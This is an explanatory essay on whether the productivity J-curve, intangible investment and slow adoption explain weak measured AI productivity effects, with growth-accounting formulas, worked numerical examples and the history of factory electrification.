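# The productivity J-curve and AI timelines: do hidden investment and slow reorganisation explain weak field results?

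## Why weak productivity figures matter to AI forecasts

The productivity J-curve is a pattern that some economists expect in productivity statistics after a major new technology arrives. Firms first put money and staff time into training, new procedures and other preparations that statisticians do not count as output, so measured productivity growth understates true growth. Years later, the preparations raise output, and measured growth overstates true growth. On a graph, the measurement error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) developed a formal model of this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve*, partly with AI in mind.

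The idea matters to people who forecast AI because two kinds of evidence about AI conflict. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, have risen fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how many hours they take a skilled human and tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of capability sped up around 2024, when developers released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Epoch cautions that progress may be slower on tasks where it is hard to check whether the work is correct.

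Measured effects on the economy are much smaller. US output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026), only a little above the average since 1947 of just over 2% a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*). Growth in the third quarter alone was much faster, at an annualised 4.9%, but quarterly figures swing widely. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged that AI's effect on national productivity growth had been small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Gao (2026), in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？*, describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70% of firms used AI, but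 more than 80% of the executives saw no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Some forecasters infer from weak productivity figures that powerful AI is still far off. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Patel (2025) blamed AI's narrow use in firms on missing abilities, called slow adoption an excuse, and put human-like AI a decade or two away. Patel shortened that forecast in November 2026. Others reply that every great technology looked like this at first. Gao quotes the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom as saying that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. Generative AI is still within its first five years, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The economist Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that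 we may be on the descending part of a J-curve.

A third group relies on other evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra relied on METR's investigation inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check the basis for this claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Serious people have therefore lately put powerful AI anywhere from one year to two decades away. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, traces similar disagreements over jobs to several separate unknowns, including how fast AI improves and how fast it spreads through the economy. Productivity figures are hard to interpret because they reflect both at once.

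### Four basic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that measures it, illustrates it with an example about digging trenches. Alice employs ten people who dig a mile of trench a day by hand. Bob employs two people who dig the same length each day with an excavator, so his labour productivity is five times Alice's.

That comparison leaves out what Bob paid for the excavator. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. If the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, Alice and Bob use the same total inputs for the same trench, and their TFP is equal. Carlos, with two employees and an identical excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. His TFP is 50% higher than Bob's, and his equipment doesn't explain the difference. For a whole economy, TFP growth is the output growth that remains after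 statisticians subtract the growth of inputs. A country that merely buys more excavators can therefore raise its labour productivity without raising its TFP.

Suppose Carlos gained his advantage by spending a month last year teaching his two diggers to handle the excavator well and working out a better schedule. They dug less trench that month, but he gained a lasting asset. Economists call spending on lasting assets without physical form, such as training, redesigned processes, software and organisational know-how, intangible investment. Official statistics include some of it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the agency already treats research, software and artistic originals as capital. Carlos's lessons are not counted, so the records show one unusually unproductive month at his firm followed by years of unexplained efficiency, which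 is the J-curve on a very small scale.

A general-purpose technology is used widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The electric motor, for example, has wide uses because it can drive a sewing machine, a lift or a refrigerator. Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged that AI meets all three conditions, and Carollo and colleagues reached much the same view in 2026. The need for further inventions delays the productivity gains, just as a motor could not cool food until somebody designed a refrigerator around it.

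### Solow's remark and what it was about

The debate over missing productivity gains is older than generative AI. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow, whose work underlies the measurement of TFP, reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, for the New York Times. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage of it. They added that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because the results would depend on how effectively firms used the technology.

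Solow (1987), in *We'd Better Watch Out*, called this a "cop-out". He thought the two authors were as embarrassed as everybody else that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, including Japan. He then wrote the famous line, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

US labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Growth recovered to an average of 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell to 1.3% from 2005 to 2016, according to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. Many economists saw the recovery as the delayed benefit of computers. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) were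 less sure in *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, because they found little lasting gain in computer-heavy manufacturing industries once they excluded computer makers.

Solow's line was a complaint about people who announce a revolution and then excuse it from the obvious test, though it is easy to quote as reassurance on the grounds that computers eventually raised productivity. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain away weak AI results is open to the same complaint. The rival explanations for weak figures also predate AI. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, assessed seven, including that the gains would come with time, as they had with electricity, and that computers were simply less productive than people thought. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has since revived the puzzle for AI, which he finds everywhere "except in the incoming macroeconomic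 data" (Fortune, 2026).

### Four reasons why results may lag capability

A field measure is any measure of what AI does in real work, from a trial inside a firm to national productivity. In their 2019 chapter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave four possible explanations for disappointing productivity figures: false hopes, mismeasurement, gains that a few firms capture and then waste resources defending, and lags while firms put the technology to use. It helps forecasters to separate two kinds of lag, since some firms lose output while they reorganise and others have hardly started. The explanation about captured gains applies mostly to uses such as targeted advertising and automated trading, where one firm's profit is partly another's loss. AI could be excellent at these tasks and still add little to national output.

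The remaining explanations for weak productivity figures are mismeasurement, adjustment cost, slow adoption and missing capability. A hypothetical accounting firm with 100 accountants who file 10,000 tax returns a year illustrates how they differ. The firm buys an AI system, and a year later an outsider compares the number of returns with the number of staff.

Under mismeasurement, ten of the accountants spent the year writing checklists, tidying client files and training their colleagues. The other 90, with the AI's help, filed 10,000 returns between them. The outsider divides 10,000 by 100 and sees no change at all. But the firm also produced a set of procedures and skills that will serve it for years, and a full count of output would include them. Nothing real is lost. (In the 2019 chapter the word covers more, including free apps that people enjoy but that add little to GDP. Brynjolfsson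 and colleagues cite several studies against that wider kind of mismeasurement as the main cause of the slowdown after 2004.)

Adjustment cost is output that the firm loses. For example, if a new system clashes with the old filing routine, accountants may enter data twice and hunt for documents, so the firm files 9,000 returns instead of 10,000. That output is lost even if the next year goes smoothly. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) cites research on manufacturers that hit similar bottlenecks when AI tools did not match their existing practices. The same paper describes the J-curve as a temporary dip in efficiency, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the name for the measurement error. The distinction matters because better statistics would remove the error but would not recover the lost output.

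But perhaps hardly anyone at the firm uses the system. Five accountants adopt it and file 150 returns each, while the other 95 still file 100 each. The total rises by 2.5% to 10,250, and the outsider could easily miss that the five users became 50% more productive. This is slow adoption, and it is common. The executives in the survey that Gao describes used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter of them did not use it at all.

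In the remaining case, the AI lacks the necessary capability. Every accountant uses the system daily, the training is over, and the firm has rebuilt its procedures around the AI, but the firm still files 10,000 returns. The system handles routine returns well but misjudges unusual ones, and an accountant has to go through every return to find the unusual ones. Waiting will not help this firm unless the AI improves. Gaps like this can persist while benchmark scores climb. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the METR work that found such rapid growth on checkable tasks, models also tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

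Mismeasurement and missing capability produce exactly the same total, and slow adoption produces nearly the same one. Someone with access to the firm could tell the explanations apart from timesheets, usage logs and records of rework, but outsiders have to wait and see how the total changes. If the cause was mismeasurement, the total rises to about 11,100 when the ten accountants go back to filing. If it was adjustment cost, the total recovers from 9,000 as the confusion clears. If it was slow adoption and the other 95 accountants come to match the five early users, the total reaches 15,000. If it was missing capability, the total stays at 10,000 until a better model arrives.

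A forecaster who attributes a weak productivity result to mismeasurement, adjustment costs or slow adoption may discount it, because the AI could already do the work. The low figure would then reflect bookkeeping, disruption or the number of users, and would be poor evidence about ability. If the cause is missing capability, the figure is direct evidence that the AI cannot yet do the job, and the forecaster should count it in full. The size of the discount should depend on how likely each explanation is, which forecasters need evidence to judge.

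The discount applies only to forecasts of what AI can do. A forecast of when AI will change the accounting profession has to include slow adoption, because the change depends on it. The explanations are also hard to separate. The 95 accountants who ignore the system may be set in their ways, or they may have tried it in January, caught it making mistakes on unusual returns, and given up. A forecaster who attributes all non-use to slow adoption assumes that the system's shortcomings played no part, which is the point in dispute.

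### The main kinds of field measure

Field measures differ in how exposed they are to each of these explanations.

- National productivity is output per hour, or TFP, for a whole economy, and all four explanations can hold it down.
- Firm performance means the output, sales, profits or market value of companies that adopt AI, which researchers compare with those of companies that do not.
- In trials inside firms, researchers give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others, so slow adoption matters much less, although clumsy early use can still drag the results down.
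- Suites of paid tasks are collections of jobs that clients would pay a professional to do, which researchers hand to an AI system before judging whether a client would accept the work.

These measures need not agree. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity gains with investors, even though its effects are not clear in aggregate data. Both can be true if the gains are real but confined to a few firms, or if managers give AI too much credit. Testing AI systems on a set of paid tasks avoids much of this ambiguity because there are no staff to retrain or procedures to rebuild. When a system fails such a task, the most natural explanation is that it lacks the capability, unless it was missing background that an employee would have had.

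## The growth-accounting model behind the J-curve

In the hypothetical accounting firm, an outsider who counted only tax returns missed the checklists and training that ten accountants had spent the year producing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) derived a short formula for how the same oversight affects a whole economy's productivity figures. A forecaster who roughly knows how much firms spend on uncounted assets, and how fast that spending is growing, can use the formula to estimate how much growth the official figures miss.

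### The standard calculation

Growth accounting starts from a production function, an equation that links an economy's output to its inputs. Write $Y$ for output, $K$ for capital such as machines and buildings, $L$ for labour, and $A$ for TFP:

$$Y = A\,F(K, L)$$

Nobody observes $A$ directly, so economists infer its growth from the growth of everything else. In a competitive market each input earns what it adds to output, which means that an input's share of income shows how much output depends on it. If workers receive 60% of all income, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. Let $g$ stand for a growth rate and $s$ for an income share. Subtracting the contributions of capital and labour from output growth leaves measured TFP growth:

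$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - s_L\,g_L$$

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and labour by 1%, with income shares of 40% for capital and 60% for labour. Capital contributes 1.2 percentage points and labour 0.6, which leaves TFP growth of 1.2%.

Economists call this remainder the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, who also remarked that the computer age did not show up in the productivity statistics. It has also been called a "measure of our ignorance". Because it is whatever remains after the subtraction, it includes any error in measuring outputs or inputs.

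### Two omissions with opposite effects

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add two things to this account. Firms produce intangible investment, $I_U$, which statisticians do not count and which has a price of $\phi$ per unit. That investment builds up a stock of hidden assets, $U$, and the stock then helps to produce everything else:

$$Y + \phi I_U = A^*F^*(K, U, L)$$

The left side is total output, the part statisticians count plus the part they miss. The right side has an extra input, and $A^*$ is true TFP.

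Now repeat the subtraction. Let $\eta$ (the Greek letter eta) be hidden investment's share of total output, and let $s_U$ be the share of total output that the hidden stock earns. Total output grows at a weighted average of two rates, $(1-\eta)\,g_Y + \eta\,g_I$, where $g_I$ is the growth of hidden investment. The contributions of machines and labour also shrink by the factor $(1-\eta)$, because the same wages and profits are a smaller fraction of a larger total. After subtracting the hidden stock's contribution as well, true TFP growth is:

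$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,g_I - s_U\,g_U$$

The error in the official figure is therefore:

$$g_A - g_{A^*} = s_U\,g_U - \eta\,(g_I - g_A)$$

The term $s_U\,g_U$ is the missing-input error, and it makes productivity growth look too high. When newly trained accountants file more returns with no extra staff or machines, statisticians record the extra returns as a gain in efficiency.

The term $\eta\,(g_I - g_A)$ is the missing-output error. When hidden investment grows quickly, this error makes productivity growth look too low, because the figures include the hours people spend on training but not the skills they acquire.

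Some unmeasured activity barely distorts productivity figures. If a firm uses its existing know-how to produce more know-how, neither the input nor the output is measured, and the two errors can offset each other. The figures become misleading when firms use measured inputs to build unmeasured assets, or use those assets to produce measured goods.

### Why the error changes sign

The economist Olivier Blanchard gave a simple version of this logic in a published comment on *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth* by Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2003). His model economy has only labour and organisational know-how, and he assumes that its true TFP growth is zero, so any TFP growth measured in it must be an error.

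The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate an economy of this kind. Its labour and machines never change, and they produce 100 units a year. In year 1, firms begin to devote some of that capacity to training. The training never wears out, and each unit of it adds 0.1 units to output in every later year. Since the visible inputs are constant, measured TFP grows at the same rate as measured output.

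| Year | Hidden investment | Hidden stock at start of year | Total output | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100.1 | 98.1 | −0.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 100.3 | 97.3 | −0.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 100.6 | 97.6 | +0.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 100.9 | 98.9 | +1.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 101.1 | 100.1 | +1.2% |
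| 7 | 0 | 12 | 101.2 | 101.2 | +1.1% |
| 8 | 0 | 12 | 101.2 | 101.2 | 0.0% |

The statisticians report three years of decline and then four years of progress, although true efficiency never changes. At first the economy has almost no hidden stock, so the missing-output error is larger than the missing-input error. By year 7 the missing-input error is larger, because firms have stopped investing but their staff are still using the skills. In year 8 neither hidden investment nor the hidden stock is changing, so the error in measured growth is zero.

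In year 4, measured growth is already positive even though hidden investment is still at its peak. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only when it is rising, and in this economy it has to rise by more than 10% in a year, which is the rate of return on training. Otherwise, the payoff from last year's lessons outweighs the extra hours spent on new ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a real example in research and development, where hidden investment is large but has been so steady for decades that the two errors nearly cancel.

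Growth and levels also recover at different times. Measured growth turns up in year 4, but measured output does not regain its starting level until year 6. Judged by its growth rate, an economy can be well into the harvest phase while its measured productivity is still below where it began.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue for the J shape on economic grounds. Firms have to build hidden assets before they can use them, so rapid investment tends to come first. They acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't require this pattern. The model also doesn't specify how long the dip will last. The dip continues for as long as firms keep raising their hidden investment fast enough, which depends on their plans and the cost of capital. Low interest rates, for instance, could prolong it by encouraging projects that take longer to pay off.

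### The working formula

An economist applying the error equation directly would need to know how much income machines and hidden assets each generate. Even the income from ordinary capital is hard to observe, because companies mostly own their machines and pay no visible rent for them. Statisticians commonly take labour's share of income from wage data and assign the rest to capital.

Hidden assets distort that shortcut. Take an economy with a total output of 100, of which 3 is hidden investment, so that measured output is 97. Workers earn 60, machines earn 39, and hidden assets earn 1. A statistician subtracts 60 from 97 and concludes that machines earn 37, which is 2 too little. The statistician then attributes too little output growth to growth in the number of machines and too much to TFP, which offsets part of the missing-output error. Later, once hidden assets earn more than firms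 invest in new ones, the statistician attributes too much output growth to machines, which offsets part of the missing-input error.

With capital's share calculated in this way, the equation for true growth becomes:

$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,(g_I - g_K) - s_U\,(g_U - g_K)$$

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then assume that the hidden stock grows at the same rate as measured capital, or $g_U = g_K$. The last term disappears, and the working formula remains:

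$$g_{A^*} = (1-\eta)\,g_A + \eta\,(g_I - g_K)$$

True TFP growth is $(1-\eta)$ times measured TFP growth, plus $\eta$ times the amount by which intangible investment growth exceeds capital growth. Official sources supply measured TFP growth and capital growth. Economists have to estimate $\eta$ and intangible investment growth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do so partly from share prices, on the theory that investors pay for assets that accountants leave out.

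The error almost disappears in a steady state, when hidden investment, the hidden stock and measured capital all grow at the same rate. Statisticians then omit the same fraction of output every year, which doesn't affect its measured growth rate. They also omit the hidden stock, but this causes little error because measured capital grows just as fast and its residual share includes the hidden stock's net earnings.

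"Almost" is needed because the formula leaves a small remainder. If $g_I$ equals $g_K$, true growth is $(1-\eta)$ times measured growth, so with $\eta$ at 3% and measured growth of 1%, the official figure is 0.03 points too high, which is too little to matter to a forecaster. Blanchard's version also leaves measured growth above true growth in the steady state. The published paper describes the steady-state error as zero in some places and persistent in others, while Syverson's 2022 slides on the work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the more careful phrase "mismeasurement stabilizes".

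### Two cases

Suppose that firms are rushing to reorganise around a new technology. Hidden investment is 3% of total output and is growing by 30% a year. Capital grows by 3%, and the official figure for TFP growth is 1%. True growth is:

$$0.97 \times 1\% + 0.03 \times (30\% - 3\%) = 0.97\% + 0.81\% = 1.78\%$$

The official figure misses 0.78 points, which is more than two-fifths of the true growth rate.

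Some years later the rush is over. Hidden investment is still 3% of total output but has stopped growing, capital still grows by 3%, and measured TFP growth has risen to 1.8%:

$$0.97 \times 1.8\% + 0.03 \times (0\% - 3\%) = 1.746\% - 0.09\% \approx 1.66\%$$

In the harvest phase, official productivity growth rises from 1% to 1.8%, while true growth slips slightly, from 1.78% to 1.66%. A measured productivity boom in that phase is therefore weak evidence that the technology has recently improved, just as a slump in the investment phase is weak evidence that it does not work.

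Measured growth understates true growth by 0.78 points in the earlier case but overstates it by only 0.14 points in the later one. The overstatement becomes large only if firms cut their hidden investment. If they cut it by 20% a year in the later case, true growth would be about 1.06%, compared with the measured 1.8%.

### Does hidden capital grow at the same rate as measured capital?

The working formula assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling every input doubles output. If large firms earn monopoly profits, the capital share that statisticians calculate as a residual will include those profits. The formula also assumes that hidden and measured capital grow at the same rate, which is the assumption that matters most for a new technology.

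Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend it by arguing that firms often have to make the two kinds of investment together, as when a company buys computers and trains staff to use them. They add that economies have always contained much uncounted capital, such as the know-how that spread with literacy. This seems reasonable for an established technology.

The assumption that hidden capital grows at the same rate as ordinary capital is much harder to accept for a new kind of asset. If investment in the asset grows by 30% a year for long enough, its stock also grows by nearly 30% a year, while an economy's stock of machines and buildings typically grows by a few per cent. If $U$ instead covers all the hidden capital in the economy, most of which is old and grows slowly, then $g_I$ has to cover all hidden investment too, and it would be hard to believe that this total was growing by 30% a year.

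The size of the problem depends on $s_U\,(g_U - g_K)$, the term that the assumption removes. In the early case above, suppose AI-related know-how loses 15% of its value each year, the stock grows by 25% a year, and firms earn 8% on it after that loss. Hidden investment of 3% of output has to cover both the loss and the growth, which together come to 40% of the stock, so the stock is worth 7.5% of a year's output. Before the loss, it earns 23% of its value, or about 1.7% of output. The omitted term is then 1.7% of the 22-point difference in growth rates, or about 0.38 percentage points.

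Relaxing this one assumption lowers true growth from 1.78% to 1.40% and roughly halves the growth that the official figure misses, from 0.78 points to 0.40. These numbers are invented, but whenever the hidden stock grows faster than measured capital, the working formula overstates how much growth the official figures miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the fuller equation in their appendix but use the working formula for their main estimates, because the fuller one requires data on hidden assets that nobody has.

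### How much growth can stay hidden

Rearranging the working formula shows what determines the missing growth:

$$g_{A^*} - g_A = \eta\,(g_I - g_K - g_A)$$

Everything on the right is multiplied by $\eta$, so a small hidden share can conceal only a little growth unless hidden investment is growing extremely fast. Take measured TFP growth of 1% and capital growth of 3%, and ask how fast hidden investment has to grow to conceal one percentage point. (The formula is exact only for small changes, so the answers for very fast growth are rough.)

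| Hidden share of total output | Annual growth of hidden investment needed to conceal one point |
|---|---|
| 1% | 104% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% |

A new technology probably belongs near the top of this table or above it. With a hidden share of 0.3%, even if hidden investment doubled in a year, it would conceal only about 0.3 percentage points.

Fast growth in hidden investment cannot last very long either. If hidden investment starts at 3% of total output and grows by 30% a year while measured output grows by 3%, it reaches 9% of total output after five years and 24% after ten. By then about a quarter of the economy's output would be training, redesign and similar work, which people would presumably have noticed. The J-curve can therefore account for a large gap for a few years or a small gap for much longer. A forecaster who predicts a large gap for decades has to explain where the uncounted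 work is happening.

The same limit applies to the level of output. If hidden investment is 3% of true output, true output is about 3.1% higher than measured output. For AI to have doubled true output without changing the official figure, hidden investment would have to equal all measured output. So the J-curve could plausibly explain why a technology that adds a percentage point to annual growth has not yet shown up in the statistics, but it could not hide explosive growth.

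A forecaster also has to get the timing right. In slides on the work of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Syverson notes that mismeasurement can explain the slowdown that began around 2004 only if it changed in the right direction at about that time. Similarly, unmeasured spending on training could depress measured growth now only if the total has risen recently and rapidly, after subtracting any training for older systems that firms cancelled to make room for AI training. High spending on AI training today is not enough, because firms also spent a lot on training before AI, and the statistics left most of that out too.

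### An error in measurement, not a fall in output

In the toy economy, measured output drops from 100 to 97.3, but total output never falls. Households give up some consumption for a few years, but they get an asset in return, as they do when they save. Syverson's slides accordingly call the J-curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon". This distinguishes it from adjustment costs, which are real losses.

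Hidden investment and lost output are harder to separate in practice. In the appendix, Brynjolfsson and colleagues model firms as losing output when they install new capital quickly. They allow those losses to count as a kind of hidden asset, reasoning that a competitor would have to bear the same losses to catch up. An estimate of hidden assets from share prices can therefore include some output that firms actually lost.

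The model also counts hidden investment as an asset, though some of it will turn out to be worthless. Suppose two firms each take a tenth of their staff off normal work for a year, and one ends up with excellent procedures while the other ends up with procedures that nobody uses. Their measured productivity falls by the same amount. Only the first firm has a hidden asset, and its advantage won't show in its output until later. We should therefore expect a dip in measured productivity whether a reorganisation succeeds or fails.

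The J-curve accounting of Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues builds on an unpublished 2001 paper by Shinkyu Yang and Brynjolfsson, which combined growth accounting with the theory that a company's market value reveals its hidden assets. Brynjolfsson and Yang's earlier paper, *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* (1997), modelled how financial markets could reveal the intangible costs and benefits of computers. In 2003, Basu and colleagues used much the same logic to ask whether Britain was still investing in reorganisation around computers while the United States was already getting the returns. Trade economists already used the name "J-curve" for the way a country's trade balance can worsen after its currency falls, because imports cost more, and then improve as buyers adjust. Larry Summers pointed out the resemblance.

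Other forerunners supplied the idea of a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out its three defining conditions in 1995. A year earlier, Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg had modelled growth driven by a succession of such technologies in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In their model, each new technology is of little use until people have developed enough compatible inputs for it. Growth therefore comes in two-phase cycles, and output and productivity grow slowly or even decline in the first phase. In their follow-up paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, industries adopt the technology one after another, which produces a series of these cycles before sustained growth begins.

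Helpman and Trajtenberg's slow phase is a real slowdown in the economy, whereas the 2021 J-curve arises from how statistics mismeasure the economy. Both can happen at once, and they would look much alike in the official figures. Helpman and Trajtenberg thought the productivity record of electrification might support their version.

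## Economic history: how long factory electrification took

Three years after Solow's remark about the computer age, the economic historian Paul David responded to it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). (A dynamo is an electric generator.) American factories began to use electric power in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity didn't rise sharply until the 1920s. David argued that electricity did little for a factory until its owners rebuilt the factory around it. On this view, it was too early to be disappointed in computers, which by the late 1980s had spread only about as far as factory electrification had around 1900, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

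The national record confirms the delay, but its cause is less certain. Anyone using electrification as a guide to another technology needs to know that cause.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical American factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs this system and its replacement from the accounts of engineers who worked with both.

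Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For the next decade or so, manufacturers mostly used motors the way they had used steam engines. In 1895 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, visited a Connecticut textile mill that had installed electric motors. They stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill now had cheap power from a dam upriver, but its factory floor worked as before.

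During the 1890s some manufacturers switched to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft that powered one group of machines. General Electric's own works at Schenectady had 43 of these motors. A department could stop its shaft when it had no work, and architects could add wings that would have been hard to reach with a single long shaft. A factory typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total.

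The larger gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. The empty space overhead let in light and left room for cranes. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. David and Wright add that factories no longer needed strong walls to hold up the shafting, so firms could build light single-storey plants in which materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. In 1901 Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were enthusiasts speaking at engineering meetings, and they had probably chosen their best cases, but their reports help explain why salesmen began to talk less about coal.

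A few manufacturers used unit drive before 1900, but Devine concludes that it became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. The table below shows Devine's figures for electric power alongside growth rates calculated from the economist John Kendrick's productivity index, as reported by Devine.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Main electric arrangement | Growth in output per hour over the next decade |
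|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | Motors turning the old shafts; early group drive | 1.3% a year |
| 1909 | about 25% | Group drive | 1.1% a year |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading | 5.6% a year |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive | 2.0% a year (to 1937) |

It took 36 years from the first use of an electric motor to drive a factory machine until motors supplied half of factory power, and productivity growth changed noticeably only after that. Some owners took much longer to replace their old line shafts, and one shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn them in 1962.

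### Why the owners waited

Early motors were not very good, and before 1885 most delivered less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motors Westinghouse began to sell in 1892 were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current motors, but nobody had a practical way to vary their speed, which many machines needed. The machines also came with pulleys for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products for individual motors, but the engineer F. B. Duncan was complaining that there would be no permanent advance until somebody designed the motor and the tool for each other.

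Cheap power was also slow to arrive. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 electric utilities powered 57% of it. In between, utilities installed steam turbines, extended their lines and merged small local systems into large ones. According to David and Wright, the move from municipal to state regulation helped utilities build regional networks, and the real price of their power fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917.

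Customers then had to learn how to use the power. The Detroit Edison Company announced in 1905 that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation free of charge. As Devine notes, unit drive did not automatically raise productivity, and the company was in effect supplying the redesign along with the electricity.

Factory owners who looked at electric motors in 1891 and kept their steam engines often made the right financial choice, because steam was still cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. Part of the delay in electrification was a diffusion lag, the time between a technology becoming able to do something and its wide and effective use. Another part was the time engineers spent making electricity good enough, which is closer to missing capability.

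Even after electricity was good enough, many owners had reason to wait. Suppose an old mill with shafts and belts can make a bolt of cloth for $90 in wages, cotton and coal. A new electric mill can make it for $75, but paying for the new building and machines adds $25 per bolt, for a total of $100. Someone starting from nothing should build the electric mill, since a new mill with shafts would need the same $25 and cost $115 per bolt in total. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it and can't get the money back, so that owner should compare $90 with $100 and keep using the old mill until the building wears out. The better technology could therefore take decades to spread even if every owner decides sensibly.

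Real owners seem to have behaved roughly this way. Devine reports that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early and that utilities sold more easily to firms building new plants. David and Wright blame much of the slow pace before the 1920s on the cost of replacing plants that were still serviceable. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, found the same pattern in the records of individual North Carolina cotton mills. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had bought an existing factory. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in the state's cotton mills, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

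The earlier change from water power to steam was also slow. Devine points out that it required far smaller changes to the factory floor than electrification did, because a steam engine turned much the same shafts as a water wheel. Damron cites work by Richard Hornbeck and colleagues, who attribute the slow spread of steam to switching costs and to money already sunk in water power. A technology can therefore take a long time to spread even when adopting it requires little reorganisation, so a long delay is weak evidence that reorganisation was the obstacle.

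### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity?

According to David and Wright, TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital had been falling since at least 1879 but rose by about half in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were scrapping heavy shafting and moving materials through their machines faster.

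The labour market was changing too. In the decade before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived each year. War and then legislation cut off the flow, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers had a new reason to save labour, and they became more selective in hiring and tried harder to keep their workers. David and Wright explain the productivity surge as the combination of two largely separate developments, in power and in the labour market. Damron reports that growth-accounting studies, including David's 1990 article, attribute between a quarter and a half of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification.

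Damron's records of 714 cotton mills provide a mill-level check for 1905 to 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Well-managed mills may have been more likely to electrify, which would bias a simple comparison of electric mills with the rest. Damron therefore compared each mill's change in productivity over time with the change at mills that did not switch. Electrifying raised a mill's output per worker by about 10% and its TFP by about 9%.

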